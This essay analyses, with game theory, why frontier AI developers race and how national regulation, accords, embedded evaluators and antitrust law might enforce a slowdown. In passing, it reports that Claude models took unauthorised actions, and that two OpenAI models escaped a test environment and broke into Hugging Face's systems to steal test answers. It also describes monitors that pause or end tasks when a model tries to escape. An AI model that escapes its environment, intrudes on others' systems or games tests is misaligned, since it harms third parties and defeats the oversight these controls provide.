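# Domestic regulation as the enforcer of restraint among AI developers

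## How an outside enforcer changes a race between companies

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They compete to build stronger models and release them sooner, but many of their employees think a slower race would be safer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, they also say any company that slowed down alone would lose too much. They want restraint but cannot achieve it separately. Restraint here means giving up something that would help a company compete, such as faster development or an earlier release, for the sake of safety.

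One way to restrain AI developers is for a government to impose a common rule on every frontier developer in the country and punish any company that breaks it. But governments also compete with one another, and no higher authority can impose a common rule on them. According to the dependence claim, if each government would drop its rule for fear of foreign rivals, restraint among companies lasts only if the states that regulate them also restrain one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why someone might believe this claim and where it might fail.

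### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. The numbers below measure how good each result is for a company, counting its profits and its own exposure to an accident.

| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

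Company A gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, whatever company B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as an ordering of four payoffs. Racing alone has the highest payoff (4 here), followed by joint restraint (3), joint racing (1) and holding back alone (0). This can happen even if neither company is reckless or thinks badly of the other. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

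### Adding a penalty

An external enforcer, meaning a party outside the agreement that can detect and punish breaches, changes the payoffs. If F is the expected penalty for racing (the chance of detection multiplied by the fine), racing alone brings 4 − F and racing together brings 1 − F. Restraint is then the better choice against a rival that holds back when 3 > 4 − F, and against a rival that races when 0 > 1 − F. Both conditions reduce to F > 1. When F is above 1, each company holds back whatever it expects of the other, so each gets 3 and neither pays a fine.

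F must exceed the gain from racing, regardless of how much harm the racing does to everyone else. A regulator that catches every breach needs a fine just above 1, one that catches a quarter needs a fine above 4, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 10, which is two and a half times the most a company in this example can earn. Once a fine is more than a company can pay, raising it further has no effect.

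Wrongful punishment also matters. In *Reflections on the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) describes two herders who share a meadow. Each gets 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze, while a herder who overgrazes alone gets 11 and leaves the other with −1. Overgrazing again gains a herder 1 whatever the neighbour does, and a fine of 2 removes that gain if it always falls on the herder who overgrazed.

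Ostrom then considered an authority that sometimes fines careful herders and sometimes fails to fine those who overgraze. If it judges correctly only 70 percent of the time, an overgrazing herder pays 1.4 on average and a careful one pays 0.6. The difference of 0.8 is less than the gain of 1 from overgrazing, so both overgraze and each ends up at −1.4, which is worse than having no authority. With a fine of 2, the authority has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to deter overgrazing. The same arithmetic applies to the two AI companies. Strictly, F should be the expected penalty for racing minus the expected penalty for holding back, so if a regulator cannot tell the two apart, F is effectively zero, however large the fines.

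The enforcer has to be outside the bargain but need not be a government. In another version of Ostrom's game, the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. This is worthwhile as long as each herder's share of the cost is below 10, the amount each gains from cooperating. For the two companies, the equivalent limit would be 2 each. Professional sports leagues hire private monitors for much the same reason.

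### Wanting a rule that nobody follows alone

A company can ask for a rule that it could already follow, but doesn't, without being hypocritical. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard argument for this in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He began with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after a stick had badly injured the head of Teddy Green, a Boston hockey player. One player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling remarked that local television viewers knew he did not wear one. According to the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players generally skate without helmets when left to choose, yet almost always favour a compulsory rule in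 secret ballots.

The players' position matches the table. Each thought that wearing a helmet would put him at a small disadvantage, but would have worn one if the others had to as well.

A rule can also change how restraint looks to others, which a fine alone does not. Hockey players resisted helmets partly out of vanity. Schelling pointed out that a helmet may look cowardly on a player who chooses it, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing one that his league requires. Similarly, investors may read an AI company's voluntary slowdown as a sign that it has fallen behind, but they have less reason to do so if the law slows every company.

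Schelling's paper covers races with more than two players, as is the case among frontier developers. He defines k as the smallest number of players who must hold back for them to be better off than if everyone raced, even while the rest keep racing. If k equals the total number of players, only an agreement that includes everyone is worth signing. If k is smaller, a partial coalition benefits its members, although they will resent the outsiders, who do better still. In some cases, the outcome depends on how many players remain outside. For example, when enough ships hunt whales without limit, no number of whalers can gain by limiting their own catch. A common rule deals with free riders inside one country, but it does not reach developers abroad. If those developers are numerous or capable enough, the companies under the rule, like the whalers who limit their catch, gain nothing by holding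 back.

### When confidence is enough

A race may be an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, with each company preferring to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Suppose that racing alone brought 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a company that rushes ahead of a careful rival mostly raises its own risk of a disaster. Company A then does best by holding back if B holds back (3 against 2), and by racing if B races (1 against 0). Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can desert the other and be fairly sure of a hare.

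If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). A should therefore hold back when q is above one half.

Fines aren't necessary here. Schelling observed that some better outcomes sustain themselves once everyone expects them, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract, or a way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. He thought this distinction was more useful than the exact shape of the prisoner's dilemma. Expectations can still be hard to shift once a race is under way, because no company wants to stop first. A law may help just by giving all of them the same starting date. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, may help more because it directly affects q.

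It is often unclear which of the two games a real race resembles. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, pairs races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But the paper also reports having a language model match a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks to six standard games. The model judged that 604 of the risks involved real strategic interaction and matched each of those to three games on average. The instructions invited every plausible match, which raises the average, but the ambiguity still seems real. Whether a lone racer ends up with 4 or 2 depends on how likely a serious accident is and who would suffer from it, and people who otherwise agree can disagree about that.

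### Repetition in place of an enforcer

Companies also compete repeatedly, so each can threaten to race forever after the other's first breach. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash noticed in the early 1950s that if the game has no fixed end, two players who both use this strategy are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching to another.

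With the payoffs in the original table, a company that breaches gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1, and 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2. Let d be the value a company puts on the next round as a fraction of the present one. The later losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + …, or 2d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 whenever d is at least one third. So two companies that value the next round at least a third as much as the present one can deter each other from breaching without a regulator. Tit for tat, the milder policy of copying the other side's last move, has the same threshold with these numbers.

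The minimum of one third for d is low, but it rises quickly if breaches stay hidden. A company that can race in secret for two rounds before its rival reacts collects the gain twice, so d must be at least 0.58. With three hidden rounds, d must be at least 0.69.

One can also read d as the chance that there will be another round, and the threat may then work poorly for AI. A company that expects its next model to settle the race for good has no later losses to fear. The threat also fails if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. People don't always reason this way. When two RAND researchers had colleagues play a hundred rounds in 1950, the players did not simply defect throughout. Even where the threat does work, restraint is only one of several stable outcomes, and permanent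 racing is another.

### The same table between two states

If two governments replace the two companies, each can hold its developers back or let them race, and the payoffs are the same. Both race, as before, but now nobody can impose F. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. The word does not imply disorder. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Relevance of Realism*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, that without such an authority no state can be sure that a present friend will not become an enemy, and that the spread of democracy does not change this.

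States sometimes cooperate under anarchy. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) examines why they do so in some cases and not in others. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane 1985) attributes much of the difference to how far the parties' interests overlap, how many parties there are, and how much they value the future (d). Governments can therefore still rely on confidence and repetition, but no higher authority can fine them.

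Each government also chooses whether to set F at home, and that choice links the two races. A government that sets F above 1 ends the race among its own companies, and so its country holds back in the race between states. A government that fears foreign rivals can leave F at zero, or pass a rule and not enforce it. Axelrod and Keohane call such links multilevel games, and note that the games may or may not be compatible.

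States are not necessarily in a prisoner's dilemma just because their companies are. Schelling showed that when two equal blocs each decide for all their members, four different games can result, only one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are six companies, three in each country. Each starts with 1, gains 0.6 for every other company that holds back, and loses 1 if it holds back itself. If all six race, they get 1 each, and if all six hold back, they get 3 each. A company that races alone gets 4, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Each company is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. But if a government makes its three companies hold back, each loses 1 and gains 1.2 from the other two's restraint, so each comes out 0.2 ahead whatever the other country does.

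If a government binds only its own companies, they get 1.2 each and the foreign ones get 2.8. A government that cares about its own companies' results, or its own people's safety, may accept that. One that cares mainly about its standing against the other country will not, so the dilemma returns.

### What different rules cost in speed

The size of the penalty needed also depends on what a rule requires. Disclosure and audit rules make a company publish its safety plans or let outsiders inspect its work. They take staff time and reduce secrecy somewhat, but the company can keep building as fast as before. Tests that can block a release are a greater burden, mainly when a model fails or the testers are slow, but development can continue in the meantime. Limits on the pace of development slow the company directly. Advocates call this "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of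 AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. The petition "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios says more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, calls for such limits and asks Washington to back an international framework for them.

If a company gains 0.1 by skipping its disclosures while its rival complies, an expected penalty just above 0.1 is enough to deter it. A pace limit is harder to maintain. Suppose a company thinks that breaking the limit alone would win it the whole market, and values that at 20 instead of 4. The expected penalty F then has to exceed 17, and the threat to race forever in response works only if the discount factor d is about 0.9 or more.

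Governments also lose more from some restraints than from others. Requiring disclosures gives foreign rivals very little, so a government can do it without first asking what other governments will do. A strict limit on the pace of development uses up the country's lead, which is the number of months its best developers are ahead of their best foreign rivals. A government considering such a limit therefore has much more reason to care whether rival governments will do the same.

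## The view that companies can restrain themselves

The payoffs in the previous section were based on the assumption that each company is exposed only to its own accidents. But a bad enough AI disaster would hurt careful developers as well as careless ones, so each company has a selfish reason to want the whole industry to go slower. The best argument that no government is needed starts from this shared risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention, and found that the answer depends mainly on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is.

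### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In their model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has built. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change. If both race, the frontier rises faster than the threshold by 1 − g.

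There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the rate at which disasters arrive (the hazard) stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, no matter which was ahead. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing models stay risky until safety catches up.

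Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can "pace" by both moving at speed g, which keeps them on the threshold, where they face no danger and their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face hazard λ. Racing together is therefore better for both if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing. In that case pacing can't last, because either firm can secure at least the payoff from joint racing by racing forever, whatever the other does.

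The other cutoff comes from the case where a firm is ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival won't, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

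| Hazard λ | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

The middle row resembles the assurance game. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, joint pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and joint racing only 0.345, so both firms prefer joint pacing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, the firm ends up with 0.340, less than if it had never slowed down. Joint pacing therefore depends on each firm expecting the other to slow down in response.

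The time units in that example are arbitrary, so converting the cutoffs to annual risks requires some assumptions. Suppose that a firm racing against a rival that stands still would double its profits every year, that a racing rival halves this growth rate, and that safety advances at half of full speed. The firms then race if the chance of disaster is below 16 percent per year, and a leader slows down regardless of its rival only if the chance is above 29 percent. Both are very high risks for a company to believe in while still selling its product, and the cutoffs rise as extra capability becomes more profitable.

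Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces what a firm gains by racing instead. In the original example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with the gap.

The firms also have to slow down early enough. When the frontier is far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth with the danger still present, so both firms prefer to keep racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms pause only if the gap between the frontier and the threshold is below about 0.06, and two racing firms open a gap of that size in about 0.12 units of time. Self-restraint might therefore be possible at one point in a race but not a little later.

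Some of the model's assumptions make restraint look harder than it is. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted some of society's losses. Other assumptions probably make restraint look too easy. The model has only two firms, and both know the hazard. With six firms, the fastest would set the frontier for all, and one that believed the hazard was low could keep the danger high for everyone else.

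Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If the results do apply, the model weakens the dependence claim in two ways, because companies and states could both hold back without an enforcer, for the same reasons.

### What rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn about progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the model as a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. They assume that only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger and are visible to the other firm.

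Joint pacing then depends on the grim strategy of the repeated game, and hidden racing weakens it in the same way. If a firm races secretly for L units of time before the other notices, it gains a lead of L(1 − g) that its rival cannot close. In the middle range of hazards, joint pacing continues only if L is below a certain limit.

With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, that limit is about 0.61 units of time. It falls to 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6, which is closer to the point where firms do better by racing anyway. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms are only slightly better off pacing. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness makes pacing last, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag.

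Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR that works inside a company and tracks what it is building. In principle this needs no government, but every important rival would have to let evaluators in and believe what they report.

### People and language models in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people would behave like these firms. The experiment paired participants, recruited online, as competing companies. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 more per round, whatever their rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending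 after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.

A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Racing therefore leaves both players much worse off at the two higher risks but slightly better off at the lowest, where there is hardly a dilemma.

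Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The rival's last move did predict whether a player chose Unsafe. This comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would have been. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

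The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both sides had just played Safe, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

This experiment offers some support for the view that companies can restrain themselves. If people mostly copy their rivals, careful behaviour can spread too, and a rival's Safe move did make a switch to Safe more likely. But one player's recklessness could not ruin the other, so the experiment lacked the shared disaster that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The players also saw each other's previous moves immediately and perfectly, which AI companies don't.

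In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game, with 60 recorded sequences of play for each model. They compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
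| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People's play was more varied than GPT-5-nano's, which the averages don't show. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its opponent's last move, as people did, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the distance between the players and two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

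These figures are weak evidence about AI companies. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Giving it a card with the immediate consequences of each choice raised its Unsafe rate from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules had not changed. A model's choices here may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as any strategy.

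### Holding back alone

The companies' conduct in 2026 is better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted part of its training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Its product teams stopped developing new features, and each had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. Axios said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some training and slowing some releases at the start of September, but that neither was stopping.

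OpenAI also set up monitoring tools that alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the tools trigger an automatic pause if the staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment.

These pauses show that a leading company can give up some development time without waiting for its rivals. But they aren't a good test of the dilemma, because a company whose models break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, lost customers and angry officials, so it has good reason to fix the problem even if nobody else slows down. A pause that mainly benefits everyone else is harder for a company to justify. The pauses also applied only to the companies that chose them, and those companies could resume whenever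 they liked. Outsiders had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of what had stopped.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that one company's restraint can spread through a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market forces push others to copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives recruitment as his main example. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

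This view is plausible for practices whose recruiting benefits far outweigh their burdens, but less convincing for speed. A company that slows down a lot may lose recruits who want to work on the strongest models, and Amodei says that the theory works better for the company in the lead. The leader then faces an awkward choice, because staying ahead speeds up the field. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

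Anthropic has voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and has begun working with them. This closely fits Fudenberg and Koh's advice. An enforceable agreement needs to cover all rivals, detect breaches and punish them. The evaluators provide detection, but only at one company. Amodei does not think Anthropic's example alone is enough, and he now proposes legislation.

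### Promises made together

Many of the people who would have to carry out a voluntary slowdown doubt that it would work. The signatories of the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

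The open letter from frontier lab employees came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI as a company also accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says the case for the letter is that no single company or country can slow things down alone.

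The letter contained no pledge that a company could breach. The experts Nolan consulted said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The companies could not easily provide this coverage and detection for each other. The letter may still have done some good by changing expectations. When both racing and pacing are possible, it matters to each company that senior people at its rivals have said publicly that they might want to slow down. Amodei called for pacing in September, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him.

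The companies did make a joint pledge on 29 September, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

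- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

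The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether its measures should eventually become law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and a company that ignored it would pay no fine. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*), but he did not say who would sit on it. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, whereas Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

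Lack of punishment is the accord's most obvious weakness, but the other two gaps also matter. All six signatories are American, so the accord covers the main domestic rivals but no companies abroad. Its auditors provide some detection, but they report to a committee of the company's own board. The board may learn that its controls are failing, but rivals can't learn from the audits how fast the company is moving unless it chooses to publish that information, so the lag L stays as long as before. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so a company could have all four layers in place and still race as fast as it could.

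### Whether an agreement to slow down is legal

The companies might close some of the accord's gaps with a contract, as Ostrom's herders did by paying somebody to enforce their agreement, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a textbook example. Courts usually treat such agreements as illegal per se, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

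Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to an earlier scheme, proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). Under that scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and notify other developers, who would also pause work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. The paper sets out four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk varies a lot between them.

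| Version | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company pauses voluntarily, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because courts may treat it as per se illegal |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor says so | Some, though an independent auditor and objective tests may earn it a rule-of-reason hearing |
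| The law requires companies to pause | None |

A coordinated slowdown would most naturally take the form of the contract, which is among the riskiest options. The accord's audits look much safer.

Felstead proposes several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for many joint research projects and lets participants limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. But he thinks its exclusions may leave development pauses unprotected, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that address a specific risk through a transparent, reviewable and time-limited process. He also favours an exemption for sharing information about risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks.

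Other remedies would not need Congress. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could reissue the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety work. Companies could also describe a planned agreement to the Department and ask how it would respond. Such guidance is quicker to obtain but offers less protection, because private parties can still sue and a later administration can change its mind.

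One reply is that an antitrust exemption is mostly unnecessary, and Felstead concedes much of this. He thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly developing safety models are unlikely to cause serious antitrust problems, and that courts would probably uphold most such work. In his view, the harm comes from uncertainty, which may deter companies even from lawful collaboration. But he does consider agreements to pause risky, so his concession does not cover them.

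A more hostile reply is that an antitrust exemption is a pretext. Antitrust law has never prevented a company from slowing down alone, and leading companies allowed to limit output together could do so to protect their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who similarly fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbent firms. Requiring pauses to be public, short and tied to a failed test would reduce this danger, but someone, most likely a government agency, would have to check that the companies complied.

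An antitrust exemption would also leave the agreement voluntary. Willing companies could sign a contract with auditors and penalties, which would be a real gain, but a company that preferred to race could stay out. A legal requirement to pause would bind that company too, and it would avoid the antitrust problem.

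## The view that a national rule works even if other countries do not follow

People who think a national rule would be enough point out that companies can't opt out of a law. If the leading developers are all in one country, its government can make them slow down together, so none of them falls behind the others. Foreign developers could keep racing, but on this view the rule still works for as long as they are too far behind to catch up.

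Amodei has described a national rule in detail, though he also wants agreements with other countries. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has estimated what such a rule might achieve.

### What Amodei wants from his own government

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models with aeroplanes and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

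Anthropic published a legislative framework at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, with civil penalties for false statements. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from shopping around for the most lenient one.

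These rules mostly concern what a company releases, so a company that complied could still build as fast as it liked and use the results internally. By September, Amodei thought that companies also had to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

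The September plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own and Amodei asked governments to require of its rivals. The next step was "Democratic Coordination", in which AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

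He did not want companies to stop training models. In his view, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time making models safer. He dismissed calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers of later ones.

In November, Amodei turned the domestic part of the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

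- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
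- Models could not pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has begun with 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, and thinks that even a limited delay keeps a new model from working on its successor immediately. Both explanations could be true. A company that wants everyone to wait three months but waits only two weeks on its own is in much the same position as Schelling's hockey players.

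Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a company that adopted the full 60 to 90 days alone could lose much of its lead over domestic rivals with every new model. A law would make those rivals wait as well.

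In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer instead of just slowing it down. Parekh thinks the thresholds and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train, and that this is the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay.

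### Who would stop a company

The power to block releases can deter even a company that could not pay a fine large enough to deter it, because the company cannot sell a blocked model. But a company can gain from a model it never sells by using it to build a better one, so a regulator that controls only releases leaves part of the race unregulated. Extending the regulator's power to training runs closes much of this gap.

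It also gives the government much control over private companies, and Amodei wants limits on that control. The June version restricts the power to the four listed risks and includes protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The tests could come from a government agency or from private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The November version adds a defined administrative procedure for blocking a model.

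Demis Hassabis has proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. American stockbrokers already have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which collects fees from its member firms, answers to a federal agency, and can fine or expel members. Industry money might help an AI regulator hire engineers who would otherwise work for the companies. It could also make the inspectors dependent on the companies they inspect, especially if those companies can cut the regulator's budget or choose its leaders.

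OpenAI backed mandatory national requirements in September 2026, but such requirements would not necessarily stop a release. Under the framework OpenAI had published in June, developers would have to submit their models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little force unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

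OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman returned to the subject in November, hours after Amodei published his principles. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which the companies would raise only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they did not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. Such an agreement would depend on the companies' confidence in one another and on their repeated dealings, whereas Amodei's agency could stop a company that had decided to defect.

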